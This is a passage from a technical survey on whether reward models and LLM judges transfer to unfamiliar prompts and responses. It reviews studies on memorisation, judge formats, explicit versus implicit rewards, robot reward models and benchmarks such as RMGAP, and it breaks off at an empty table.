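If the gain reflects transfer, it counts against the strong form of the pessimistic view. The same base model, trained on the same labels, scored ten points higher on RewardBench, so much of the weakness would come from the training procedure, which developers can change. Others have changed the loss instead of the order of the data, for instance by adding regularisation, a penalty meant to discourage overfitting. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) separates the intention in a prompt from features of the response that don't depend on context, and trains the reward model to favour responses that fit the intention.

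### When a preference should survive a new prompt

The prompt-swap test shows that the gap barely depends on the prompt, but a gap that remains after a swap isn't always a mistake. Suppose one answer to "How do vaccines work?" is accurate and another is muddled. The accurate answer is still better if the prompt becomes "Why do people get vaccinated?" If the new prompt asks for a bread recipe, both answers are useless and it's hard to say what the gap should be, though someone might reasonably still prefer the clear one. Most random swaps are probably like the bread recipe, and nobody collected human verdicts on the swapped examples. Mao and colleagues illustrate how a swap could make the preference wrong, but they don't report how often this happens. They also tested only one reward model, on its own training data, where the gap could remain because the model had memorised the responses.

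A more informative swap would use prompts that are known to reverse the preference. The publisher could take good summaries of two different contracts and have the evaluator compare them twice, once with each contract in the prompt. Each summary should win under its own contract. An evaluator that ignores the prompt makes the same choice both times, so it gets exactly half the comparisons right. The test needs no new labels if each summary is known to be decent. Passing it is only a minimum requirement, since an evaluator could pass by matching names and still miss that a summary omits a limit on liability. Rewording the prompt, as *RMGAP* does, checks for a different fault. The correct verdict stays the same when the wording changes, so an evaluator that ignores the prompt would pass.

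*DynaCF* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed and rewrites the preferred response to neutralise its formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases while preserving the task-relevant content. It then measures how much the score gap between the two responses changes and whether the preference flips. If the rewrite did preserve the content, the preferred response is still the better one, so a flip is an error.

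The argument from training data shows that a reward model could lower its loss without using the prompt, but not that it will. A reward model starts from a language model that has learned a great deal about which answers fit which questions, and the scoring layer can draw on that knowledge. How much it does so has to be measured, and may differ between datasets.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for the features that reward models pick up from two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots. The first, PRISM, has about 1,400 users and 57,900 preference pairs. In the first turn of a conversation, the responses come from a pool of 21 language models, and users score each response from 1 to 100. The second is an English subset of Community Alignment with about 770 users and 137,000 pairs, in which users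 choose the best of four responses written by the same language model.

The researchers trained the same kind of reward model on 25 different subsets of each dataset. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. They could then ask how much better the reward model did on a pair because it had trained on that very pair. This difference is called counterfactual memorisation:

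memorisation = average P(correct) with the pair in training − average P(correct) with the pair held out

P(correct) is the probability that the reward model gives to the user's actual choice. Memorisation is the average P(correct) for a pair when it is in the training data minus the average when it is held out. If these averages are 0.95 and 0.40, memorisation is 0.55, and the model could fit the pair only by seeing it. If they are 0.97 and 0.94, memorisation is 0.03, and the model would have got the pair right without training on it. Most pairs in both datasets were like the second example.

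To find out what was associated with memorisation, Verhoeven and colleagues annotated every response with 84 features, including length, politeness and emotional tone, and added the datasets' own information about users and models. They trained a small neural network to predict the two averages and their difference from these features, then estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation for PRISM and about a third for Community Alignment.

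One strong predictor was how clearly users preferred the chosen response. The reward models became very confident on these easy pairs if they had trained on them, but did little better on unseen easy pairs than on other unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of memory. They argue that an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones. The Bradley-Terry loss may encourage the opposite, since widening the score gap on an easy pair is a safe way to reduce the loss.

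The evidence on easy pairs has a weakness in each dataset. For PRISM, the researchers put the size of the user's preference into the training loss, which may have produced part of the pattern. They didn't do this for Community Alignment, but users there gave no scores, so the researchers estimated preference strength from prompts that several people had answered.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models were not given the names of the 21 language models, but the average scores they gave each one had a rank correlation of more than 0.8 with the users' average scores. When a user preferred the response of a generally unpopular model, the reward models' accuracy dropped sharply on held-out pairs but only moderately on training pairs. They had apparently learned to recognise the style of popular models and memorised the exceptions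 in the training data.

Within PRISM, the shortcut of rewarding popular models' style is sensible, because those models write better responses on average. It becomes risky when the prompts change. A language model that people like for its conversation may be poor at summarising contracts, and an evaluator that has learned to reward that model's style would keep rewarding it in the summaries.

One model wrote every response in Community Alignment, so that dataset offers no such clue. A large part of the memorisation there involved users with no more than a secondary education, and the reward models did much worse on these users' held-out pairs. These users resembled the others in their English and choice of topics, but nearly all of them were recruited in a second wave, which the dataset's creators organised to reach less educated people. The reward models seem to have picked up something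 in this group's prompts and choices that reflects how it was recruited. Since education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, the data can't show which of them matters, or whether the group simply had different preferences.

On unseen pairs, the reward models also relied on simple rules. They generalised to pairs where the user had preferred the longer or more complex response, or the one that complied with a request, but had to memorise pairs where the user had preferred the shorter response or a refusal.

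The main experiments used a language model with one billion parameters, far smaller than those behind leading reward models. A smaller set of experiments with a three-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results, and the larger model memorised slightly more. The researchers deliberately trained for three passes over the data, although accuracy on held-out users was best after one and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stopped after one pass might see less memorisation. The links between features and memorisation are also only associations. Showing that a reward model uses a writer's style would require changing the style and checking whether the score changes.

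For the question of transfer, how Verhoeven and colleagues divided their data matters more than the size of their model. They put all of a user's conversations on the same side of the split. This prevents the reward model from learning a test user's tastes, but the held-out conversations still come from the same project, with the same pool of writers and much the same topics, so the experiment measures what this report calls interpolation. Verhoeven and colleagues show that reward models rely on shortcuts that would probably fail elsewhere, but they didn't test this. They recommend evaluating reward models on data far from the training set, and cite RewardBench 2, a later benchmark on which scores fell markedly once its creators filtered out prompts similar to common training data.

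### Fine-tuned judges outside their training format

The same worry arose earlier about fine-tuned judges, which are language models trained to write verdicts. Around 2023, several teams released small judges that performed almost as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on the teams' own tests. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tried four of these judges on one another's tests. In the JudgeLM and PandaLM tests, the judge decides which of two responses is better, and the figures are accuracies. In the Prometheus test, the judge scores a single response, and the figure is the correlation with the reference scores.

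| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus, 13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

The largest losses occur when the format changes. Prometheus was trained to score single responses, and it fails when it has to choose between two. When the researchers had it score each response separately and compared the scores, its accuracy on the JudgeLM test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%, so it failed partly because it couldn't produce the required kind of answer. Judges trained to compare responses had smaller losses, and sometimes none. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Prometheus also did as well on a test set from outside its training domain (0.87) as on one from inside it (0.86) when the format stayed the same.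 A marking scheme can help define a prompt family, so these are failures of transfer, but they are weak evidence about how evaluators handle new topics or tasks.

LLMBar, a benchmark with four adversarial sets, provides better evidence that the judges neglected the prompt. In each adversarial pair, one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better on the surface, so this test has a known correct answer, unlike a random prompt swap. The fine-tuned judges were right between 17% and 47% of the time, mostly far below random guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. The test exaggerates how much the bias matters in everyday use, because the better-looking response is wrong in every pair. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, the judges scored between 53% and 70%, still well below GPT-4's 93.5%.

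Mao and colleagues left judges that read the prompt and both responses together out of their study, partly because such judges might rely less on preferences that don't depend on the prompt. In the LLMBar results, the four judges read all three together and still chose the more polished response.

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. As evidence, they trained three new models on each judge's data, one of them about twenty times smaller than the other two. The smallest model did about as well as the others on three of the four tests. On the Prometheus test, the three models' scores had correlations above 0.95 with one another but only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models that learn the same labels well will agree whether or not they have learned anything general.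 The results on LLMBar and across formats support the conclusion better.

The researchers did find a way to detect unfamiliar cases. They compared a judge's certainty about its output with that of the language model it was built from, and sent the least certain half of the cases to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM's average over four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone.

The ranking of judges from 2024 is out of date, since both the small models and GPT-4 have long been superseded. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, cite later work in which fine-tuned judges matched larger prompted models and were less prone to common biases. But in their own experiments, all the judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training. They trained the judges from three language models with three training methods, using competition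 mathematics and multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. In every pair of responses, only one had the correct final answer, and the same model had written both, so the judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better writer. They then tested the judges on new responses to both training questions and unseen ones.

That loss has at least two possible explanations. The judge may have memorised the correct answers to its training questions and compared new responses with them, which it cannot do when the question is new. Or it may have learned to check reasoning in a way that works only near its training examples. Only the second would be the kind of failure to generalise that matters to the publisher. The unseen questions came from the same two datasets as the training questions, so the loss appeared without any change of prompt family.

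## The case that evaluators can learn to transfer

If evaluators transfer poorly because of tendencies they learn in training, different training should help. Mao and colleagues change the pairs that a reward model is trained on at each step. Other researchers have tried to preserve more of what the underlying language model had already learned, to change how the evaluator produces a score, or to train it on a wider range of tasks with explicit criteria. There is also a statistical reason to expect wider training to help.

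### Why the number of families matters

Suppose the publisher's evaluator has to learn a single number, the value that labellers place on brevity. This value varies between prompt families around an overall average, and the evaluator estimates the average from k families with m labelled pairs in each. If it applies the estimate to a new family, then

expected squared error = τ² + τ²/k + σ²/(km)

where τ² is the variance of the true value between families and σ² is the noise in a single pair. Take τ² = 1, σ² = 100 and 5,000 pairs in total. The expected error is 2.02 if all the pairs come from one family, 1.12 if they come from ten and 1.03 if they come from a hundred. Doubling the number of pairs in the same ten families only reduces it from 1.12 to 1.11.

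Variety also makes shortcuts less likely to survive training. Suppose a preference for longer summaries has a 50% chance of being right in any given family, independently of the others. With one training family, the shortcut has a 50% chance of working throughout training. With ten, that chance falls to about one in a thousand, so the shortcut will almost certainly raise the evaluator's loss in at least one family.

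Adding more families does not remove the first term, τ², because no single value for brevity suits them all. But a real evaluator reads the prompt, so it could learn how the right value depends on the request, for instance that labellers want fuller summaries of legal documents than of press releases. Each family is roughly one data point for learning this dependence. Fifty pairs from each of a hundred families therefore contain a good deal of information about it, whereas five thousand pairs about news contain almost none.

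The argument assumes that the training families and the new family are independent draws from a common population. The publisher's families don't meet this assumption, because the publisher has labels for news, where people can judge summaries quickly, and none for contracts, where lawyers are expensive. If the families that are expensive to label also have different standards, adding more families that are cheap to label will help less than the formula predicts.

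A theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 doesn't require the familiar and new data to come from the same population. Under the theorem, an evaluator's error on the new data is at most the sum of three quantities: its error on the familiar data, a measure, specific to evaluators of its type, of how different the two datasets are, and the lowest combined error that any single evaluator of that type could achieve on both.

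The middle quantity compares how often two possible evaluators disagree on familiar and unfamiliar data. If two of them disagree on 5% of news pairs but 40% of contract pairs, news labels do little to help choose between them, and this quantity is at least 35 percentage points. A model with billions of parameters can nearly always represent two evaluators that agree on news but disagree on contracts, so the limit is usually too high to be a useful prediction. It does show why transfer is difficult. Many evaluators fit the familiar data equally well, and training has to favour one that also works elsewhere.

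### Preserving the language model's knowledge

One way to help an evaluator transfer is to keep it close to the language model it started from, which was trained on text about contracts even if no labeller has compared summaries of them. Ordinary reward training can damage this knowledge because the new scoring layer starts with random weights, and correcting its early errors also changes the rest of the network.

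Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original output layer, which predicts the next word, alongside the new scoring layer. Both layers read the same hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes from the text. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

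The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and α sets the weight of the text-generation loss. In the simplest version, the text-generation loss falls when the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response. In two other versions, it falls when the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The text-generation loss penalises changes to the hidden states that would improve the scores but ruin the model's ability to write text. Yang and colleagues derived these losses by asking how to train a reward model against a language model that exploits it, although their final method relaxes the derivation.

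The reward models had two billion parameters and were trained on either 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. The familiar test was a held-out part of the same collection. The shifted tests were HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human preferences between answers to questions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. The table gives pairwise accuracy for the simplest version of the paper's method, for standard training and for an ensemble of three reward models.

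| Training pairs | Method | Familiar test | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | Added text-generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | Added text-generation loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

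With 400,000 pairs, the added loss raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the familiar test and by 6.4 and 2.2 points on the two shifted tests. We would expect this pattern if the method improves transfer specifically and not just overall accuracy. With only 40,000 pairs, the model trained with the added loss did better on both shifted tests than the standard model trained on 400,000, but slightly worse on the familiar test, so a publisher that looked only at familiar accuracy would have preferred the larger dataset.

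The transfer gap isn't informative here. It is negative for the standard model on HHH-Alignment, presumably because those pairs are easier or have cleaner labels.

The gains are less consistent on RewardBench. With a seven-billion-parameter model and 40,000 pairs, one version of the method raised the average from 68.2% to 78.3%. With the two-billion-parameter model and 400,000 pairs, the version in the table averaged 70.8%, compared with 68.2% for standard training and 70.6% for label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. On the reasoning questions, that version did no better than standard training, and label smoothing scored twelve points higher.

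It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from preserving the original representation. Yang and colleagues preserved it completely by freezing the language model and training only a new scoring network on top, and this was the least accurate method on all three tests at both data sizes. The hidden states evidently have to change, and the added loss may help partly because it teaches the model more about the preferred responses. The general claim holds either way, because changing the training loss improved accuracy on unfamiliar data without new labels.

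### Explicit and implicit reward models

A developer can also choose between an explicit reward model, with its added scoring layer, and an implicit one, whose score is

r(x,y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and yields an implicit reward model with no extra training. The implicit reward for response y to prompt x is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to y given x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the model assigned before training, and β is a constant.

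Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets in turn. They tested each on held-out examples from the same dataset and on five other datasets, using three language models with two to seven billion parameters. On the held-out examples, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, so neither type had an advantage. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. They report that across five distribution shifts the implicit models were 3% less accurate on average and 7% at most, apparently relative to the explicit models. Both types were less accurate on the other datasets than on the one they were trained on.

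Those datasets differ in prompts, responses and labellers all at once. Lin and colleagues therefore also trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries, with both sets labelled by the same group of people. Stiennon and colleagues had tried a similar shift. The explicit model again did better.

One explanation for the difference was that implicit models have a harder task, because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that is much easier to check than to solve, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Their implicit models told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for explicit models. The implicit models couldn't produce a single valid route, so a model can evidently learn to judge responses without learning to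 write them.

Their own explanation is that implicit models depend more on the exact words of a response. They worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of another response, assuming hidden states stay fixed. In an explicit model, the score rises if that response's hidden state is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Since hidden states largely reflect meaning, a response's score can rise after training on one that makes the same point in different words. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which words the responses share. Making one wording more probable can make another wording of the same answer less probable, and so lower its score.

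In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement, and both types judged the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far below random guessing.

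The implicit models no longer have this disadvantage in domains far from the training data. The table gives accuracies averaged over the six language models, after training on general chat data and, separately, on mathematics.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
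| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, the explicit models led by about six points on new wording, but the implicit models led by about ten on mathematics and code. The mathematics and code results are the relevant ones for transfer, because paraphrasing a response doesn't create a new prompt family. Lin and colleagues found that explicit models did better on new datasets, but those datasets covered chat, instructions and summaries, not code or reasoning. Explicit models therefore handle new wording better, and probably new sources of chat too. It is uncertain which design is better for a distant domain, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the reversal on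 mathematics and code to future work.

For the optimistic case, the last row of the table matters more than the choice between designs. After training on mathematics alone, both designs were close to random guessing on chat and code, even though they were right on 97% of new examples from their own dataset. After training on general chat, which covers many kinds of request, both were well above chance on mathematics and code. The comparison isn't controlled, because the datasets differ in other ways and chat preferences are harder to predict than correct answers. But the result is what we would expect from the argument about the number of families.

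### Broader data and explicit criteria

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, set out to build one evaluator for many robots and tasks. It receives an instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", which serves as the prompt, and a video of a robot's attempt, which serves as the response. It then scores the attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). The same written criteria apply to every task, even ones as different as folding a towel and opening a fridge.

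Most public robot videos show successful demonstrations. An evaluator trained only on those could learn to give every video the top score of 5. Lee and colleagues therefore kept the videos and changed the instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Language models wrote the new instructions and checked the resulting scores. Lee and colleagues also cut some videos off partway through the task. The new instructions provide examples of the same response getting different verdicts under different prompts, which Mao and colleagues found missing from ordinary preference data.

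The training set has 45,072 examples. The test set has 2,831, each checked by a human annotator, and none of its original task descriptions appear in the training set. Training reduced the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one, from 0.892 to 0.665 for an eight-billion-parameter model and from 1.032 to 0.845 for a smaller one. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, GPT-5 mini (since superseded), had an error of 0.691.

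The improvement was uneven. The test set has 23 subsets, mostly from different robot laboratories, and the larger model's error after training ranges from 0.10 to 1.39 across them. The error was lower than before training on 19 subsets, the same on one and higher on three. On Austin VIOLA, a set of household tasks, it rose from 0.70 to 1.20. The three subsets where the error rose all had fewer than 400 training examples, but so did some where it fell a great deal. Those three also had fewer than 100 test examples each, so the smallest of the increases may be due to chance.

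Two features of the test limit what it can show about transfer. Every subset in it also contributed training examples, so the instructions were new but the robots, rooms and camera angles were often familiar. If each laboratory's data count as a family, the test measures interpolation. The test examples were also made in the same way as the training examples, by rewriting instructions and cutting videos. When Lee and colleagues left these artificial failures out of training, the smaller model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, which is worse than before any training. But on RoboArena, a subset with natural failures and human scores, the error hardly changed (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). Some of the overall gain may therefore come from learning what the artificial failures look like.

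A trial on a real robot arm provides evidence that doesn't depend on this process. Lee and colleagues used the larger model's scores to train the robot on two tasks in settings the evaluator hadn't seen. Success rates over 20 attempts rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When the robot was trained with human scores, the success rates reached 75% and 90%. The evaluator had seen other tasks with the same type of arm, so the trial shows transfer to new tasks on a familiar type of robot.

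The criteria in RoboReward are the same for every prompt. A generative judge, a language model that writes out its assessment before giving a score, can write criteria for each prompt. DeepSeek-GRM, which DeepSeek described in 2025, learns to write principles for judging the responses to a particular prompt, then a critique based on those principles, and then the scores. For a contract summary, such a judge might write that a good answer must mention any limit on liability, and then check whether the summary does. It could do this without training on labelled examples about contracts, provided that the language model has learned what matters in a contract. A user can also supply the criteria directly, and the judge must then follow a marking scheme it did not see in training.

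Having a judge write principles doesn't remove the problem of transfer, because the judge still has to produce the right principles for an unfamiliar request. If it has learned to write "the answer should be detailed" for every prompt, it has the same bias as a reward model that favours length. However, a lawyer could read and correct the principles for contracts, which is much less work than labelling thousands of response pairs.

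### A benchmark where the prompt decides

*RMGAP* raises doubts about how much of this progress has reached the evaluators developers use. The benchmark tests whether an evaluator changes its preference when the prompt asks for something different. It has 1,097 instances from chat, writing, reasoning and safety, each with four responses to the same basic request. The responses differ in five aspects of style: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the most suitable of the four.

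One instance is about the meaning of "armed robbery". One of its prompts asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a short, formal response. Another asks for an explanation aimed at teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a long, casual one. Each tailored prompt has three phrasings, so every instance has twelve prompts, and the benchmark has 13,164 in total.

Each response is the right choice under only one of the four tailored prompts. An evaluator that ignores the prompt will always pick the same response, so it will be right exactly 25% of the time, the same rate as random guessing. Each comparison has a known intended verdict, unlike those made with Mao and colleagues' random swaps.

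Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose language model instructed to rank all four responses, was the best of the 24 evaluators and chose the right response 49.27% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model with eight billion parameters, almost matched it at 49.16%. The 24 also include a reward model trained with Yang and colleagues' method, which preserves the hidden states, and it scored no higher than 49.27%. Two implicit reward models scored 31.07% and 29.91%, not much better than evaluators that ignore the prompt. An explicit reward model from the same family as the better of these two scored 39.26%.

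A result of 49% is nearly twice the chance level, so the best evaluators do use the prompt. The result is also less of a drop from their pairwise accuracy than it may seem, because choosing the best of four requires judging three comparisons correctly at once. The reward model was right on 69.97% of pairs, so if its errors were independent, it would choose the best of four only about 34% of the time.

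On the benchmark, one small generative judge that scored each response separately chose correctly only 20.02% of the time, below chance. This is probably because it often gave two responses the same score, which counts as an error. The judges that ranked all four responses together did better but were unstable. Qwen3-235B produced the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt only 16.34% of the time, compared with 57.95% for the Skywork reward model. All the generative judges in the comparison were general-purpose language models given scoring instructions, so the results don't show how well a judge trained to write its own principles would do.

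Someone who expects training to improve transfer can reply that following a stated style preference is only one kind of transfer. All four responses in *RMGAP* are meant to be acceptable in substance, and the mathematics and code answers passed checks for correctness. A publisher that moves from news to contracts, however, needs an evaluator that notices missing clauses. An evaluator could do this well but be poor at telling a formal tone from a highly formal one, or the reverse. *RMGAP* also has no matching test on familiar prompts, so it can't show how much accuracy these evaluators lose on new ones.

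The highest achievable score is also unknown. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people inspected a random 20% of the instances. Without a figure for how often human judges pick the intended response, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 51% is evaluator error and how much comes from prompts that don't single out one response. The benchmark also tests evaluators as their developers released them. Like the data Lee and colleagues created for robots, its tailored prompts place the same response under prompts that call for different verdicts, but it includes no experiment that trains a reward model on such data.

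## The case that new responses matter more than new prompts

Even if a publisher only summarises news, its responses will change, because it will switch to newer language models and may train one against the evaluator. Some researchers have found that such changes in responses reduce an evaluator's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do. If that holds in general, the publisher should label summaries by new models before it labels new kinds of document. The evidence comes mainly from two experiments that changed prompts and responses separately. Neither used new prompts that call for a different kind of judgement, as the publisher's contracts do.

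### Scrambled and translated text

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested one reward model on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data. The model, from the open chatbot project OpenAssistant, was a version of DeBERTa, a language model far smaller than today's. The researchers scrambled the prompts, the responses or both, changing each word with a set probability by deleting it, replacing it or inserting a random word. At 25%, a sentence about mending a relationship picks up words such as "juryman" and "trombidiid", and at 75% it is nonsense. They repeated each test with ten sets of random changes.

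Scrambling the responses reduced accuracy more than scrambling the prompts did. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy and confidence fell less than LeVine and colleagues had expected. In a milder test, they machine-translated the English text into French, German and Spanish, and translating the responses again reduced accuracy more than translating the prompts did. The table gives averages over the three languages.

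| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. Changing the prompts hardly affected calibration, and translating them slightly improved it. Scrambling the responses a little reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text.

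A model that is 52% confident and right 52% of the time is well calibrated but nearly useless, so good calibration on nonsense doesn't help much. The overconfidence on lightly changed responses matters more, because summaries by a new language model are probably closer to lightly scrambled text than to nonsense. The publisher therefore can't rely on low confidence as a warning sign for those summaries.

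### An energy score for unfamiliar input

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar input from the scores alone, which would work even if the evaluator's developer disclosed nothing else. They adapted the energy score, a measure from research on classifiers:

energy = −ln(e^(r(x,A)) + e^(r(x,B)))

A classifier gives a class a higher score the more an input resembles that class's training examples, so low scores for every class suggest an unfamiliar input. The adapted version uses the two responses' scores instead of class scores and treats high energy as a sign of unfamiliarity.

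The energy score detected changed responses better than changed prompts. In the translation test, its ROC-AUC was 0.73 when only the responses were translated, 0.63 when only the prompts were, and 0.77 when both were. All three values are too low for the score to be used as an alarm. When only the prompts or only the responses were translated, a threshold that correctly classified 95% of either the familiar or the translated examples misclassified around 70% of the other group.

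Another problem with using a reward model's scores in this way is that they measure quality, whereas a classifier's scores measure resemblance to known classes. Two bad summaries of an ordinary Reddit post should both score low, so their energy would be high even though nothing about them is unfamiliar. The method may therefore detect scrambled summaries partly because they are bad.

The energy score also depends on the prompt's offset, which the training comparisons do not constrain. Two responses that score 2 and 0 have an energy of about −2.1. If the evaluator scored both three points higher, its preference would be the same, but the energy would be about −5.1. A new prompt could therefore look more or less familiar just because its scores are higher or lower overall.

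### Robustness or neglect

The small effect of changed prompts has two possible explanations. The evaluator may be robust and still judge well when the prompt is unusual, or it may judge mainly by the response, as the prompt-swap test of Mao and colleagues suggests for another reward model. A robust evaluator should also judge well on contracts, while one that judges mainly by the response will keep rewarding whatever made a good news summary.

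Testing an evaluator on scrambled prompts can't show whether it is robust or just ignores the prompt, because the correct answer doesn't change. If labellers preferred summary A of a post, the test still counts A as correct after the post is scrambled, and both kinds of evaluator pick A. Translating the prompt has the same weakness. *reWordBench* (2025) defines robustness as consistency under changes that preserve meaning, and any test that uses this definition also has the weakness if the changes are to the prompt.

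Completely random prompts contain nothing about the post, so any remaining accuracy must come from the responses. The modest fall in accuracy suggests that the DeBERTa model got most of its accuracy on these pairs without the prompt. But perhaps it didn't need the prompt, because one summary was visibly clumsier than the other. The result doesn't show how the model would do on pairs where the prompt is needed to tell which summary is better.

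The comparison between prompts and responses is also uneven. Both responses share a prompt, so changing it may move their scores in the same direction, and an equal shift does not affect pairwise accuracy. Scrambling two responses changes each score separately and can easily reverse their order. It can also reverse the true preference, for instance by destroying the key sentence in the better summary, and the evaluator's correct judgement is then counted as an error. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the original labels may not hold under heavy scrambling.

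In mathematics, deleting the prompt can affect a reward model much less than altering it. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model pick one. Across four sets of problems, average accuracy was 64.4% for the language model alone, 66.5% when the reward model picked the solution, and 66.1% when it picked without seeing the question. The reward model's scores changed much more when the researchers replaced the numbers in the question with random ones, so it was not ignoring the question entirely.

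One explanation is that a worked solution repeats most of what the question contains, so deleting the question removes little information, while altering it creates a contradiction. That would be sensible behaviour, but pairing a solution with a question from a different problem changed the scores less than altering the numbers did, even though such a solution is at least as wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward model's scores depend more on whether the text is consistent than on whether the problem has been solved.

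A test that distinguishes a robust evaluator from one that ignores the prompt needs meaningful new prompts that change which response is preferred. Changing either the contract or the request does this. A tenant who asks when things are due should get a summary that lists the deadlines, while one who asks what they will cost should get one that lists the payments. A robust evaluator prefers the right summary in both cases, even for a kind of contract it never saw in training.

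*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) contributes more than 20,000 examples, each with a prompt, a context that describes what the user wants, and two responses. Every context is paired with another that reverses the preference, so an evaluator can succeed only by using the context. GPT-4 Turbo generated the examples, and the researchers chose clear cases so that people would agree with the labels, which also made the examples rather easy. Failing such a test would be strong evidence that an evaluator ignores the context, but passing wouldn't show that it knows what matters in a lease, for example.

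Looking at the scores themselves also helps, because pairwise accuracy doesn't show shifts common to both responses' scores. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) score each response under its own prompt, a generic instruction, several wrong prompts and three paraphrases. A good evaluator's score should stay the same under a paraphrase and fall under a wrong prompt. An evaluator that ignores the prompt would give the same score in both cases.

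### Results in the four cells

Hong and colleagues ran the larger and more realistic of the two experiments, using fluent responses from real language models. It covers all four cells of their grid, which crosses seen and unseen prompts with seen and unseen writers. Human labels for all four cells would have been expensive, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to produce synthetic gold labels for which response was better, and tested how well the new reward models predicted them. The labels are therefore consistent across cells, but the results measure agreement with ArmoRM, which may have systematic errors of its own.

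Hong and colleagues took their prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. They chose 51,200 prompts at random for training and used two of the four responses to each. The other two responses formed the in-domain test, and they took the unseen prompts from the remainder of the dataset. To test on responses from unseen models, they generated new responses to both sets of prompts with four other models (Gemma-2-2B, OLMo2-7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Mistral-Instruct).

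They reported pairwise accuracy for the in-domain cell and Kendall's tau for the other three. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is therefore (1 + tau)/2. The table uses this formula to put all four cells on one scale. It covers reward models with standard Bradley-Terry training.

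| Reward model | Neither new | New prompts | New writers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
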